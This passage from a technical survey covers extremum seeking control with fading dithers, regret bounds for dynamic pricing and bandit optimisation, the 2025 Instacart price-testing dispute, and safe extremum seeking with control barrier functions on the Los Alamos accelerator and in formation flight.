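The remedy was to let α decay to a small positive number β instead of zero. With β = 0.02, the vehicle followed the source. This makes the guarantee only practical again, with an error in the setting roughly proportional to β and a performance loss roughly proportional to β². The dither can still start large, so the vehicle avoids the violent start that a constant small dither would cause.

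Yilmaz and colleagues used this variant on the solar panel from the start because of sensor noise and changing sunlight. Their β of 0.1 shrank the dither from 20 percentage points of duty cycle to 2, which, by the quadratic formula, cut its standing loss to a hundredth. The controller closely tracked the moving optimum as they gradually shaded the panel and then uncovered it. Their hardware test therefore supports shrinking the probe to a small size but provides little evidence about letting it disappear.

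Yilmaz and colleagues, in their paper on moving optima, worked out how the optimum must move for a search with a vanishing probe to track it exactly. If the probe fades exponentially and the dither frequency is constant, the optimum's speed must decay faster than e^(−λt). An optimum that moves at a steady speed doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one that rests for an hour and then jumps.

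If the probe fades more slowly, the search can track an optimum that moves more. In one simulation the amplitude fell like 1/(1 + 0.1t)^0.5, and the search followed an optimum that drifted to infinity at an ever slower rate. Flat optima also call for slower fading. At the bottom of (θ − 2)⁴ the curvature is zero, so no finite gain exceeds λ/k. The probe can still vanish there, but its amplitude has to fall as a power of time instead of exponentially, unless the dither's frequency rises.

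In theory, a rising frequency also allows the search to track an optimum perfectly even as it moves away exponentially. The designer has to know roughly how fast the optimum can move, and the machine and sensor have to respond at ever higher frequencies. In the simulation of this case, the experimenters stopped the growth after 40 seconds. By their formulas, the frequency had by then risen from 1 to about 120 radians per second, and a constant dither of about 0.02 remained from then on.

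### Letting the slope control the amplitude

All these schedules fix the fading in advance, whether or not the search has made progress. Bhattacharjee and Subbarao tie it to the estimated slope instead. In the simplest form of their rule, the amplitude a changes as

da/dt = −λ a e^(−γ|slope|),

where γ sets how strongly the slope matters. On a steep part of the curve the exponential is tiny and the dither hardly fades. Near a peak it approaches 1, and the dither decays at the full rate λ. One of their two schemes estimates the slope with a Kalman filter, a standard method for extracting a signal from noisy data. The other uses the smoothed demodulated signal that the loop already produces.

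Bhattacharjee and Subbarao compared their two schemes with the shrinking dither that Tan and colleagues proposed in 2009, on a curve with a lower peak at −0.48 and its highest peak at 0.88. All three searches started at −1 and reached the highest peak. The new schemes took about 3,000 and 2,000 seconds, compared with 5,000 for the older one. The older search also kept swinging by about 0.2 after its dither had nearly gone, because it lacks the new schemes' filters.

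The theory guarantees somewhat less than the comparison suggests. Their theorems require a sufficiently small starting amplitude, which they say nobody can calculate analytically, and they do not guarantee that the search will cross a lower peak. Convergence is only practical, because the line of resting points remains. A small slope can also mean that the search is on a flat stretch far from a peak. On the two-humped curve of the previous section, the slope at a setting of 7 is only −0.28. With γ at 5, one of the values in their simulations, the dither would already be fading there at a quarter of its full rate.

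A dither can also stop for a while and then resume. In *Extremum Seeking with Intermittent Measurements*, Labar, Ebenbauer and Marconi (2022) studied a search whose measurements are regularly interrupted, as when rescuers follow an avalanche victim's beacon that transmits a short pulse about once a second. In a simulation with pulses of 0.17 seconds, an ordinary search diverged because each gap between pulses cut a dither cycle short, so the swings no longer cancelled. When the controller froze both the setting and the dither during each gap, the search became as accurate as with continuous measurement, though slower.

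This kind of pause is harmless because the dither resumes at its old size. But under Bhattacharjee and Subbarao's rule, the amplitude can only fall. If the optimum moves after the dither has died out, the dither does not return, even if the slope at the old setting is steep.

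## Price experiments: the least that learning can cost

Noise makes a vanishing dither risky for a vehicle or a solar panel, and it is the main difficulty for a shop. Sales vary with the weather, paydays and chance, so a shopkeeper learns very little from one day at a higher price. This noise sets a minimum on the performance lost to learning, however cleverly the seller experiments. The usual measure of this loss is *regret*, the total shortfall over time compared with acting optimally from the start.

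*Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) studies a seller who charges a price p and sees a demand of α + βp plus a random shock. The seller knows neither α nor β. Average revenue is p(α + βp), which peaks at p = −α/(2β). In one of the paper's simulations, α is 1.1 and β is −0.5, so the best price is 1.10 and brings in 0.605 per period. The paper's motivating example is consumer lending. A bank can quote each applicant a different interest rate and sees hundreds of applicants a day, yet it often leaves its rate unchanged for long periods.

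### A wrong price that looks right

An obvious way to set prices is to fit a line to all past sales, charge the price that would be best if the line were correct, and refit after each sale. Keskin and Zeevi call this the greedy policy and cite a consultancy's finding that this kind of pricing is common in many industries.

Suppose the greedy seller in the example believes that demand is 0.8 − 0.286p. The best price would then be 1.40, with a predicted demand of 0.40. True demand at 1.40 is 1.1 − 0.7, which is also 0.40, so sales match the forecast and the seller has no reason to change the price. But revenue is only 0.56, about 7% below the best possible, because the seller underestimates how strongly customers react to price. Thousands more sales at 1.40 would give a more precise estimate of demand at that price but no information about the slope.

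A self-confirming line of this kind exists for every price at which anyone buys. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, prove that with linear demand and normally distributed shocks, there is a positive probability that the greedy policy's price never converges to the best one. Their proof covers only the case in which the price sticks at the highest value the seller allows, and they concede that this may be very unlikely and that a manager would raise the ceiling. Their simulations suggest that prices also settle inside the permitted range, practically always at a wrong value.

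An extremum seeker whose dither has died out can also rest at any setting. An agent that knows its target is better off. Den Boer and Zwart compare the seller with a controller that must steer an output to a given level. The controller can also hold a wrong line that its measurements confirm, but if the output matches the forecast, the output is at the target and the error does no harm. Regret in that problem can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. Learning is expensive for the seller because its target is unknown.

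### The square-root law

To learn the slope, the seller has to charge prices slightly different from the one that looks best. If the difference is a, then near the peak the probe again costs about a², in suitable units of money.

The benefit depends on the total squared probing, A, which is the sum of a² over all periods so far. As with the dither, the variance of the estimated slope is proportional to 1/A. An error in the slope produces a proportional error in the price, and the revenue lost is the square of the price error. The seller therefore loses about κ/A per period to imperfect knowledge, where κ is larger when demand is noisier. Over T periods, the total is

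total loss ≈ A + κT/A.

The first term rises with A and the second falls. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at A = √(κT), which gives

smallest total loss ≈ 2√(κT).

With κ = 1 and T = 10,000, the best A is 100. A constant probe of 0.1 gives this value, because 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The total loss is 200, half from probing and half from the remaining error. Halving the probe to 0.05 reduces the probing loss by 75 but increases the error loss by 300, for a total of 425. Doubling the original probe to 0.2 also gives 425.

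Making the selling period four times as long only doubles the total loss, so the average loss per period falls slowly towards zero. Noise affects the loss through κ, which is proportional to the variance of the shocks, so the total loss is proportional to their standard deviation, as Keskin and Zeevi also find.

The formula understates the loss from a constant probe because it assumes the seller has the final A from the first day. A seller who probes at 0.1 has an A of only 1 after 100 periods and loses more in the meantime. If ignorance loses the seller at most 1 per period, the total loss is about 660 instead of 200.

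Probing heavily at the start avoids most of this. Probes of size 1 for the first 100 periods and none afterwards cost about 200 in all. But the seller must know T in advance and be able to afford probes ten times as large. If sales continue for a million periods, the error left after the first 100 periods costs about 10,000, five times the minimum for a million periods.

If the probes shrink over time, their size can be set without knowing T. When the amplitude falls as t^(−1/4), the squared amplitude is c/√t and total squared probing grows as 2c√t. The loss from imperfect knowledge in period t is then κ/(2c√t). This loss and the loss from probing both shrink as 1/√t, so neither comes to dominate. With the best c, the total loss over T periods is about 2.8√(κT), or 283 in the example. The amplitude starts at 0.84 and is still 0.084 after 10,000 periods.

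This is much slower than the exponential fading in the previous section. Under noise, an exponentially fading probe accumulates only a finite A, however long it runs, so the loss per period never falls below a fixed level.

### Pricing rules that follow the schedule

Keskin and Zeevi give two conditions for balancing learning against earning. After t periods, the sum of squared deviations of past prices from their average must have grown at least as fast as √t, and the sum of squared deviations from the greedy price must have grown no faster than √t. Any pricing rule that meets both conditions keeps its regret over T periods within a constant times √T log T. Regret can grow in proportion to T if the seller always charges the greedy price, which violates the first condition, or runs price tests in a fixed share of periods, which violates the second.

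Under one of their rules, the seller charges the greedy price unless it lies within κ′t^(−1/4) of the average past price, where κ′ is a constant the seller chooses. If it does, the seller moves it out to that distance. Den Boer and Zwart had proposed much the same thing using a *taboo interval*, a slowly shrinking band around the average past price that the next price must avoid. These rules add a deliberate probe only when the price has not moved enough by itself.

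Another rule uses two fixed test prices in roughly √t of the first t periods and the greedy price in the rest. Its regret grows at the same rate, but a few customers see a very wrong price, whereas under the taboo interval many see a slightly wrong one.

Keskin and Zeevi also simulated other rates of fading. With the t^(−1/4) schedule, regret grew as the square root of T. It grew as T^0.64 when the amplitude fell faster, as t^(−3/8), and as T^0.70 when the amplitude fell more slowly, as t^(−1/8). Regret grew fastest, as T^0.80, when the squared spread grew only as log t, which corresponds to an amplitude of about t^(−1/2).

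Prior knowledge can reduce the loss much further. Suppose the seller has charged one price for years and knows the demand at that price exactly. Every sale at a different price reveals something about the slope, including sales at the price that looks best. If the best price is a distance x from the old one, A grows by about x² per period at no extra cost, and the losses add up to roughly (κ/x²) log T. With x = 0.5, the loss in the example is about 40 instead of 200. Keskin and Zeevi prove that log T is the right rate here, provided that the old price is not the best one. The greedy policy can still fail because it may drift back to the old price, the only price at which sales reveal nothing new about the slope. In their simulation, its loss grew in proportion to time even though it knew the demand at the old price.

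### Why no method does better

No pricing rule can make expected losses grow more slowly than the square root of the number of periods, T. Keskin and Zeevi's proof uses the fact that what the seller can learn about the best price depends on the summed squared distances between the prices charged and the best price, and the revenue lost is proportional to the same sum. A seller who has lost R so far therefore has an amount of information at most roughly proportional to R, and must expect to lose at least about κ/R in the next period. A total that grows at this rate reaches √(2κT) after T periods, which is 141 in the example.

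The theorem is a worst-case result that assumes a linear demand curve, independent shocks and a best price strictly inside the permitted range. For every pricing rule, there is some demand line on which regret is at least a constant times √T, although the rule may do better on others.

Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proves a similar limit for any agent that minimises an unknown convex (bowl-shaped) function using only noisy measurements of its value. For every strategy, there is a quadratic function on which the average loss over T measurements is at least 0.02 d/√T, where d is the number of settings and T exceeds d². The total loss is then at least 0.02 d√T. For one setting and 10,000 measurements, this lower bound is only 2, so the theorem shows how the loss grows but not how large it would be in practice.

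Shamir also shows that finding the optimum can be much easier than performing well during the search. If only the final answer counts, the agent's error on a quadratic function can fall as d²/T, a faster rate that it gets by probing far from the optimum. For example, the curves w²/2 − 0.1w and w²/2 + 0.1w have minima at 0.1 and −0.1. They differ by 0.02 at w = 0.1 but by 0.2 at w = 1, so the agent needs about a hundredth as many measurements at w = 1 to tell them apart. This method suits a laboratory that can throw away its test samples, but a seller whose tests are real sales loses revenue on distant probes.

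Distant probes are also informative only if the agent knows the curve's general shape. Shamir constructs smooth bowl-shaped functions that look almost identical far from their minima. On these functions, even the final error falls no faster than d/√T.

The same limit appears in the control of machines. In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), Simchowitz and Foster study the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. A state x changes to Ax + Bu plus random noise, where u is the control input and A and B are unknown. A known quadratic cost penalizes large states and inputs. Simchowitz and Foster prove that regret must grow as √T, though some researchers had conjectured that it could grow as slowly as log T because the cost curves upwards so strongly.

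A controller that always follows the same rule can't fully identify the system it controls, just as a seller who never changes the price can't learn the demand curve. Suppose the next state is x + u, and the controller always sets u = −0.6x. The next state is then 0.4x. If the next state were instead 1.3x + 1.5u, the same rule would also give 0.4x. The two systems call for different controllers, but no amount of data collected under this rule can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the controller has to deviate from the rule, which costs money.

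The best achievable method adds random noise to the input that currently looks best. Simchowitz and Foster let the variance of this noise fall as 1/√t, so its typical size falls as t^(−1/4), the same schedule as for prices. Their lower bound is again for the worst case, here among systems close to a given one, and it holds only for long enough runs. Their upper bound assumes that the agent is given a controller that already keeps the system stable. This assumption matters most for safety, because it means the agent must start with a safe way to behave. The added noise is Gaussian, so its size has no upper limit, and the theorem bounds total cost but doesn't rule out a single dangerous input.

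### Many settings at once

A supermarket that changed its thousands of prices in step would learn little. Keskin and Zeevi show that a seller with several products must vary its prices in every direction, or it learns only a relation among the unknown demand parameters. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (2024) considers a seller who sees d facts about each sale before setting the price, and recommends probes of size d^(1/4) t^(−1/4). Earlier rules ignored d and, by this standard, explored too little.

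The general problem is *bandit convex optimisation*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each of n rounds, an agent picks a point in d dimensions and sees only a noisy loss at that point. An algorithm from 2005 had regret that grew as √d n^(3/4). By 2017, theorists had reduced the dependence on n to √n, and most later progress has been in reducing the dependence on d. *Online Newton Method for Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Fokkema, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of about d^3.5 √n. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) presents a method that achieves d^1.5 √n when the loss function stays the same in every round, but the method is hard to tune.

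Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret*, prove a regret bound of d^1.5 √n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of settings. The bound holds even if an opponent changes the loss function every round in response to the agent's earlier choices. For 100 settings, the factor in front of √n is 1,000, compared with 10 million in the bound of Fokkema and colleagues and 100,000 in the previous best bound. Regret here is measured against the best fixed choice in hindsight, so the result does not guarantee that the agent will follow a moving optimum. The bound is also too loose to be useful in practice. With the constants in the theorem, it improves on the obvious maximum loss of 1 per round only if the agent plays more than 10^40 rounds.

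Rajaraman and Han (2026) prove a lower bound in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*, showing that no method can beat d^(4/3) √n in long runs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, developed the proof under their guidance. The proof uses difficult functions whose useful information lies inside a narrow tube. Measurements outside the tube reveal almost nothing about where the minimum is, so the agent must incur losses to find the tube before it can start searching for the minimum. The two results both grow as √n and differ only by a factor of d^(1/6), about 2 for 100 settings.

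### What a cap on the probe does

A designer worried about harm may want to limit the size of each probe. The square-root law suggests what the designer would give up by doing so, although applying the law to a safety limit is an inference.

With probes no larger than a cap ā, A grows by at most ā² per period, so reaching a given A takes at least A/ā² periods. Reaching the best A of 100 in the example takes 100 periods with a cap of 1, 10,000 with a cap of 0.1, and 40,000 with a cap of 0.05. As with the dither, halving the cap quadruples the learning time. In Shamir's analysis of quadratic functions, the algorithm probes at a distance ε and its error bound is proportional to d²/(ε²T), so halving ε also requires four times as many measurements to keep the same bound.

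The agent performs worse while it is still learning, so a cap on probe amplitude adds less loss the longer the agent will run. The best constant amplitude is (κ/T)^(1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 periods and 0.05 for 160,000. A cap of 0.05 therefore more than doubles the loss over the shorter run, from 200 to 425, but adds nothing over the longer one.

### Grocery prices on Instacart

In December 2025, price experiments on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, became the subject of a public dispute. Instacart let retailers show different shoppers different prices for the same product. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, investigated the tests with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the advocacy group More Perfect Union. According to Groundwork's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025), the tests used an AI pricing program called Eversight.

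Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes live tests with 437 shoppers in four cities. Researchers helped the shoppers add the same items to their carts at the same time, so ordinary price changes over the day could not explain the differences in price. News accounts give a smaller number of participants. For example, *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) mentions about 200 volunteers who checked 20 items in September.

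At one Seattle store, a box of crackers cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89, as 6abc reported in *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025). The higher price is 23% above the lower one. Around the midpoint of $4.44, the probe has an amplitude of 45 cents, or about 10%.

Instacart confirmed the tests but disputed how they were described. In a reply quoted by CBS (2025), it said the tests were "not dynamic pricing" because prices "never change in real time". It added that retailers had long tested prices in physical stores and that ten of its retail partners did so in the app. It also called the price differences "negligible", according to Foodbeast's *Instacart Confirms A.I. Pricing Tests That Charge Shoppers Different Amounts*.

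The company's point about real time is compatible with a price experiment. Showing two groups of shoppers different prices at the same time measures demand better than raising the price for a week, because weather and paydays affect both groups alike. The comparison with physical stores is weaker, because everyone in a shop can read the same shelf label, while a shopper using an app cannot see what others pay.

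Consumer Reports (2025) asked the public to petition state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate. On 22 December, thirteen days after the report appeared, Instacart said it was ending the programme. The Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) that the programme was meant to help grocers and other retailers learn what prices customers would pay. By then Instacart also faced an FTC probe, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

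Shoppers who saw the higher prices paid for part of what the retailers learned. The square-root law leaves out their share because it counts only the seller's lost revenue. Suppose demand is linear, the product costs nothing to supply, and the seller tests prices 10% above and below the best price. The test costs the seller 1% of revenue, but a shopper who buys at the higher price pays 10% more. The seller's loss grows with the square of the price change, while the shopper's grows in proportion to it, so when the change is small, the seller loses a much smaller percentage than the shopper does.

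Shoppers as a group need not lose during such a test. Under the same assumptions, those who see the lower price gain slightly more than the others lose, since they also buy more. Whether this held on Instacart depends on what the single price would have been without the test. The campaigners' estimate of up to $1,200 a year per household may describe a household that often sees the higher prices, but it cannot be every household's loss compared with the average price, because other shoppers paid less than average. Retailers can also use what they learn to raise prices later, which would cost shoppers who never took part in a test.

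Groundwork Collaborative described Instacart's customers as unsuspecting. The theory represents a bank's loan applicants or a shop's customers only as a demand curve, so it leaves out any objection they might have to being tested. Instacart's customers did object once they knew about the tests, and a retailer that measured only its sales would have had no warning of this.

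## The Los Alamos accelerator: probing when the safety limit is also unknown

An agent can use a second measurement to detect a risk of harm that its objective does not reflect. Safe Extremum Seeking, a variant of the basic loop, uses this measurement to track how close the system is to a limit. *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* (Williams, Scheinker and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the method at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center, whose proton accelerator is about one kilometre long.

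The accelerator drifts out of tune as its parts warm up and age. Every year, operators spend weeks retuning it around the maintenance period and hundreds more hours while it runs. Simulations often cannot replace this work, because the machine is complex and keeps changing. The beam carries up to 800 kilowatts, about 80 times the power of a typical welding torch. A stray beam can instantly burn a hole in the beam pipe, destroying the vacuum and irradiating nearby components.

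Williams and colleagues describe the task with two functions of the magnet strengths θ. J(θ) is the quantity to minimize, such as the error in the beam's width. The *safety function* h(θ) is non-negative exactly when the machine is within its limits. In their simulations, h is based on the share of the beam that gets through, minus 80%. The controller has to lower J while keeping h at or above zero throughout the search, using only measured values of both functions because it has no formula for either.

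Researchers have also used Bayesian methods (see the section on the quadrotor) to tune accelerators under safety limits. But Williams and colleagues object that these methods need new data whenever the machine changes.

### One dither for two slopes

Each magnet gets a dither of amplitude *a* at its own frequency. Demodulating the measured J with a magnet's dither gives the slope of J for that magnet, and demodulating h with the same dither gives the slope of h, so finding the slopes of the limit takes no extra probing. No two frequencies may add up to a third, because curvature mixes two dithers into a signal at the sum of their frequencies, which would distort the slope estimates for the magnet dithered at that frequency.

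An ordinary search would now simply follow the slope of J downhill. The safe version also has to satisfy the rule

h′ + c h ≥ 0,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and c is a positive constant. With c at 1 per second, h may fall by at most 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, and by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.1. At zero, it may not fall at all. If h is already negative, it has to rise, and the deeper the breach, the faster. Control engineers call a function used in this way a *control barrier function*, and the correction that enforces the rule a *safety filter*.

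The correction follows from the rule. Let ∇J and ∇h be the lists of slopes of J and h, one entry per magnet, and suppose the settings move with velocity −∇J + v, where v is the correction. Then h changes at the rate ∇h · (−∇J + v), and the rule becomes

∇h · v ≥ ∇J · ∇h − c h.

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, plain descent already obeys the rule and v can be zero. Otherwise, the smallest correction that works points along ∇h, because a sideways component would move the magnets without changing h. This gives

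v = [max(∇J · ∇h − c h, 0) / |∇h|²] ∇h.

*Local Practical Safe Extremum Seeking with Assignable Rate of Attractivity to the Safe Set* (Williams, Krstic and Scheinker, 2024) gives an example that can be solved by hand. It has two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, with cost J = θ₁² + θ₂² and a safety measure h = θ₁ + θ₂ − 1 that must not be negative. The cost is lowest at (0, 0), but h is −1 there. The best permitted point is (0.5, 0.5), where the cost is 0.5 and h is at its limit of 0.

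Suppose the search is at (1, 0.5) and c is 1. Then J is 1.25 and h is 0.5. The slopes are (2, 1) for J and (1, 1) for h, so plain descent would lower h at a rate of 3, while the rule allows only 0.5. Dividing the excess of 2.5 by |∇h|² = 2 and multiplying by ∇h gives a correction of (1.25, 1.25). The settings therefore move with velocity (−2, −1) + (1.25, 1.25) = (−0.75, 0.25).

After 0.1 seconds they are at (0.925, 0.525), and the cost has fallen to 1.13 and h to 0.45. A plain descent step of the same duration would have reached (0.8, 0.4), with a cost of 0.80 and h at 0.2, and the next such step would have crossed the limit. The corrected search increases θ₂ because this allows θ₁ to fall further, although increasing θ₂ alone raises the cost.

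A larger c allows a faster approach to the limit. With c at 8, the rule would allow h to fall at a rate of 4 at this point, so the correction would be zero. On the safe side of the limit, the correction never makes the settings move faster than plain descent would.

The real controller uses estimated slopes and multiplies the whole velocity by a learning gain. It also caps the factor 1/|∇h|², because an estimated slope near zero would otherwise produce a very large correction.

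### What practical safety guarantees

If the slopes were exact, h could never fall below h(0)e^(−ct), where h(0) is its starting value. A search that started safe would stay safe, and one that started in breach would recover at least exponentially. With estimated slopes, the guarantee is weaker. Williams, Krstic and Scheinker (2023), in *Semi-Global Practical Extremum Seeking with Practical Safety*, prove that

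h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−rt) + error,

where r is c times the learning gain.

The error term can be negative, so the theorem allows a breach. But the designer can make any breach as small as desired by tuning the amplitude, filter speed and learning gain. This guarantee is called *practical safety*. Like the convergence theorem of 2005, this one shows only that suitable constants exist, not how large the breach will be with a given set of them.

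Part of the error comes from the start of a run, when the slope estimates are still wrong. In the proof, the gain is so small that the settings barely move before the estimates settle. In their tests, Williams and colleagues also kept the gain at zero for the first one to three dither periods. The magnets were already dithering then, so the starting settings had to be safe even with the dither added.

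The theorem also requires that the slope of h is not zero anywhere on or beyond the limit. If h had a small hump in the unsafe region that peaked at −0.2, its slope would be zero at the peak and would not indicate the direction to safety, so the search could get stuck in breach of the limit. The cost J must have a single lowest point within the limits and no other flat point there.

The version of the theorem used for the accelerator assumes that J and h respond immediately to the settings. This is a suitable assumption for a beam travelling close to the speed of light, since the dither is slow by comparison. The dither also causes no mechanical wear, unlike in an engine throttle, because it changes only the currents in electromagnets. However, the instruments can be slower than the beam. In his dissertation, *Safe Extremum Seeking with Applications to Particle Accelerators*, Williams (2024)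 mentions diagnostics that need several bunches of particles for one reading, and networks that update at a fixed rate. He lists the effect of such delays on safe extremum seeking as an open problem.

### Why the probe crosses the limit

When the lowest cost lies beyond the limit, as in the two-setting example, the best permitted point is on the limit. A successful search ends up there on average, but the dither keeps moving the settings to both sides of the limit. At (0.5, 0.5), a dither of 0.1 on each setting moves h by up to 0.2, and h is negative about half the time. Switching the dither off would end these breaches, but the controller would then stop measuring the slopes of the limit.

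For a given machine, a wide enough margin can turn practical safety into a guarantee that the limit is never breached. Suppose a signal s must never fall below 0.5. Williams and colleagues suggest setting h = s − 0.6, so that the controller treats 0.6 as the limit. If h then dips to −0.1, s is still at 0.5.

The designer must be sure that the dither and the starting transient will not push s more than 0.1 below the controller's limit. This requires an upper bound on how steeply s varies with each magnet, so the designer must know something about a function that the method treats as unknown. The effects of several magnets also add up. If each of six dithers can change s by 0.02, together they can lower it by 0.12, which is more than the margin.

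A margin also costs performance. In the two-setting example, a margin of 0.2 moves the best permitted point to (0.6, 0.6) and raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.72. A smaller dither needs less margin but more measuring time. (The next section describes a barrier that keeps every probe inside the limit.)

Williams and colleagues recommend a separate system that shuts the machine down when h becomes too negative, rather than relying on the filter to prevent a catastrophe. Los Alamos already has this kind of protection, which cuts off the beam if radiation spikes or too much beam is lost. It serves the same purpose as the detonation detector on Draper and Li's engine.

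### A hundred simulated starts

In one simulation, four magnets shaped the beam for proton radiography, a technique that uses protons to image explosives and other dense objects. The target was a spot 2.5 centimetres across, and at least 80% of the beam had to survive. Williams explains in his dissertation that some loss is unavoidable in this kind of accelerator, and that operators regard about 80% survival as close to safe as they can hope for.

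The researchers changed the magnet settings at random by up to 20% of their default values and kept 100 starting points at which at least 20% of the beam survived. They ran the safe search and an ordinary search for 2,500 steps from each starting point. The ordinary search generally came closer to the target size, but its beam losses varied widely.

The paper reports that every safe run ended with "approximately 20% or better beam remaining", and the dissertation repeats the phrase. This is probably a slip for 20% lost, or 80% remaining. The controller's limit was 80%, and every starting point already had at least 20% remaining, so the phrase as printed would describe no improvement.

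Even with the corrected figure, the test is limited. The beam code accurately predicts the shape of the real beam but cannot simulate particle loss. The researchers therefore added their own loss formula, which they did not fit to data. It gives a small loss that grows with beam size and a much larger one when the main part of the beam touches the pipe. The result describes where the runs ended, not how many of the runs that started safe stayed safe throughout. Some runs may have started far below the limit, so the test is partly one of recovery.

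### Six magnets and the weighted penalty

The usual way to make an ordinary search safer is to add a penalty for lost beam, multiplied by a weight w, to the quantity being minimized. Williams and colleagues compared this with the safety filter on six simulated magnets near the front of the accelerator, using a more detailed code that tracks individual particles and includes their mutual repulsion. The goal was to make the beam as small as possible while about 80% of it survived. They concede that operators do not tune this section for exactly that goal.

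The safe search approximately kept to the limit for every value of c they tried. A smaller c only made it approach the limit more slowly. The penalty method's outcome depended on the weight. With no penalty, about 30% of the beam was lost. Some weights let the search cross the limit, while others reduced performance. A weight of about 0.07 would have matched the safe search, but finding it would have required many trials or prior knowledge of the machine.

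The two-setting example shows why the weight w is hard to choose. If the search minimizes J − w h instead of J, the lowest point is at (w/2, w/2), where h = w − 1. A weight of 0.5 leaves the search well past the safety limit, at h = −0.5. A weight of 2 keeps it safe but gives J = 2, four times the lowest permitted value. Only a weight of 1 leads to the best permitted point, (0.5, 0.5), and that weight depends on the slopes of J and h there. The safety filter computes the right weight during the search from the slopes it measures, and its formula gives 1 at that point.

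The safe search also produced a narrower beam along the pipe than the search without a penalty. Neither controller measured the beam's width along the way, but the result makes physical sense because beam is lost where it touches the pipe. Here, enforcing the measured limit also reduced a risk that neither controller measured. This benefit depends on the choice of h, and a different limit might have left the beam wide in places where no instrument measured it.

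### The hardware run

The test on the real machine used three steering magnets in the same front section. The particles there have an energy of 750,000 electronvolts, about a thousandth of their final energy, so the experiment did not steer the full 800-kilowatt beam.

The safety signal was the current hitting a collimator, a device that intercepts stray beam. No more than about half a milliampere was supposed to hit it, and the limit was written as −0.5 milliamperes because the beam's hydrogen ions are negatively charged. The controller also tried to maximise the current measured further downstream. The two aims conflict if the beam becomes too narrow at the collimator, because the particles then repel each other so strongly that the beam spreads out and is lost later.

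Operators tuned the magnets by hand. The researchers then deliberately detuned them, which put the machine in an unsafe state, and started the algorithm about four minutes into the recording. The algorithm restored the original operating condition, with the downstream current back at 1.8 milliamperes and the collimator reading near −0.5.

This is good evidence that the method can recover from a breach on a real, noisy machine, but weaker evidence that a search which starts within the limit will stay there, because the run started outside it. Williams and colleagues report one hardware run, with no other method for comparison. They set the controller's limit at −0.5 without a margin, and the search settled close to it, so we should expect it to cross the limit sometimes. They considered this acceptable because the collimator current only had to stay approximately within a small range.

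Apart from the error term, the theorem guarantees only that a breach in this run, with c at 1 and a learning gain of 0.03, halves about every 64 steps. On a section of the machine where a breach could burn through the pipe, the separate shutdown system would have to act long before the breach had halved.

### A recovery rate the designer can choose

Recovery is slow because the 2023 theorem covers distant starting points by making the learning gain small, and the gain multiplies the recovery rate. The designer chooses c but does not know beforehand how small the gain must be.

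In the 2024 version by Williams, Krstic and Scheinker, the recovery rate no longer depends on the gain. From an unsafe start, h recovers at the chosen rate c or faster, apart from an error that shrinks with a smaller dither amplitude, a faster dither and faster filters. With c at 0.1 per second, a breach halves in at most about 7 seconds. In exchange, the guarantee is only local, so the search must start near the best permitted point with nearly correct slope estimates. The proof also assumes a quadratic cost and a straight-line limit. The paper tests the method only in simulations, with one and two settings.

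This version also replaces the abrupt maximum in the filter with a smooth approximation that always corrects a little too much, so the averaged search settles slightly inside the limit. In the two-setting simulation with c at 1, however, the formula gives an h of only about 0.001 at the point where the search settles. The dither has an amplitude of 0.25 on each setting and moves h by nearly 0.5, so the designer still needs a proper margin.

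### Several limits at once

An accelerator can fail in more than one way. *Generalized Multi-Constraint Extremum Seeking* (Williams, Cortés and Scheinker, 2025) extends the filter to several limits and to quantities that must stay at a fixed value. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the velocity closest to plain descent that satisfies all the constraints. The same dither supplies the slope of every limit.

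This works only if the rules are compatible, meaning that wherever several of them restrict the motion, some direction leads away from all those limits at once. The slope and limit estimates also have to start close to their true values. The paper states a theorem on convergence and practical safety but only sketches the proof. It tests the method on one simulated problem with two settings and two limits, where the search converged on the best permitted point from various starting points.

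### Flying in another aircraft's wake

An aircraft can save fuel by flying in the vortex behind another one. In flight tests, NASA found up to 22% less drag at the best position. That position moves with the wind and the leading aircraft. Close to it, the vortex's rolling effect on the following aircraft abruptly reverses, which can make the pilot lose control.

Kim, Crespo and Acheson (2026), in *Fuel-Efficient Formation Flying via Constrained Extremum Seeking*, combine the 2024 safety filter with several other additions to extremum seeking. Their controller dithers the aircraft's position by one foot sideways and vertically. Drag is hard to measure quickly, so the controller measures the rolling moment caused by the vortex, which is largest close to the position of least drag. The rolling moment also defines the safety limit, because the aircraft is in danger when the moment falls below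 zero. They set the controller's limit at 0.0033 to leave room for the dither, wind gusts and noise. They say that hard guarantees are impossible because the function is unknown, and that simulations and flight tests have to determine the margin.

They tested the controller in a detailed simulation of an F-16 fighter. When the vortex moved sideways towards the aircraft, the rolling moment fell below zero in a search without the filter but stayed positive with it. Danger and poor performance coincide here, so even an ordinary search tends to move away from the limit, and the filter mainly makes it do so faster.

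To save fuel, the controller also switches its dither off when the rolling moment has stayed above a chosen threshold for three seconds. The dither returns if the signal drops below the threshold, unlike the probes described earlier, which fade permanently. But the factor that fades the dither also multiplies the safety correction, so the correction is off too while the aircraft holds its position without a dither. After the smoothed signal drops, both take 4.5 seconds to return to full strength. This was fast enough in the simulation, but a faster vortex could carry the aircraft past the limit before the correction had fully returned.

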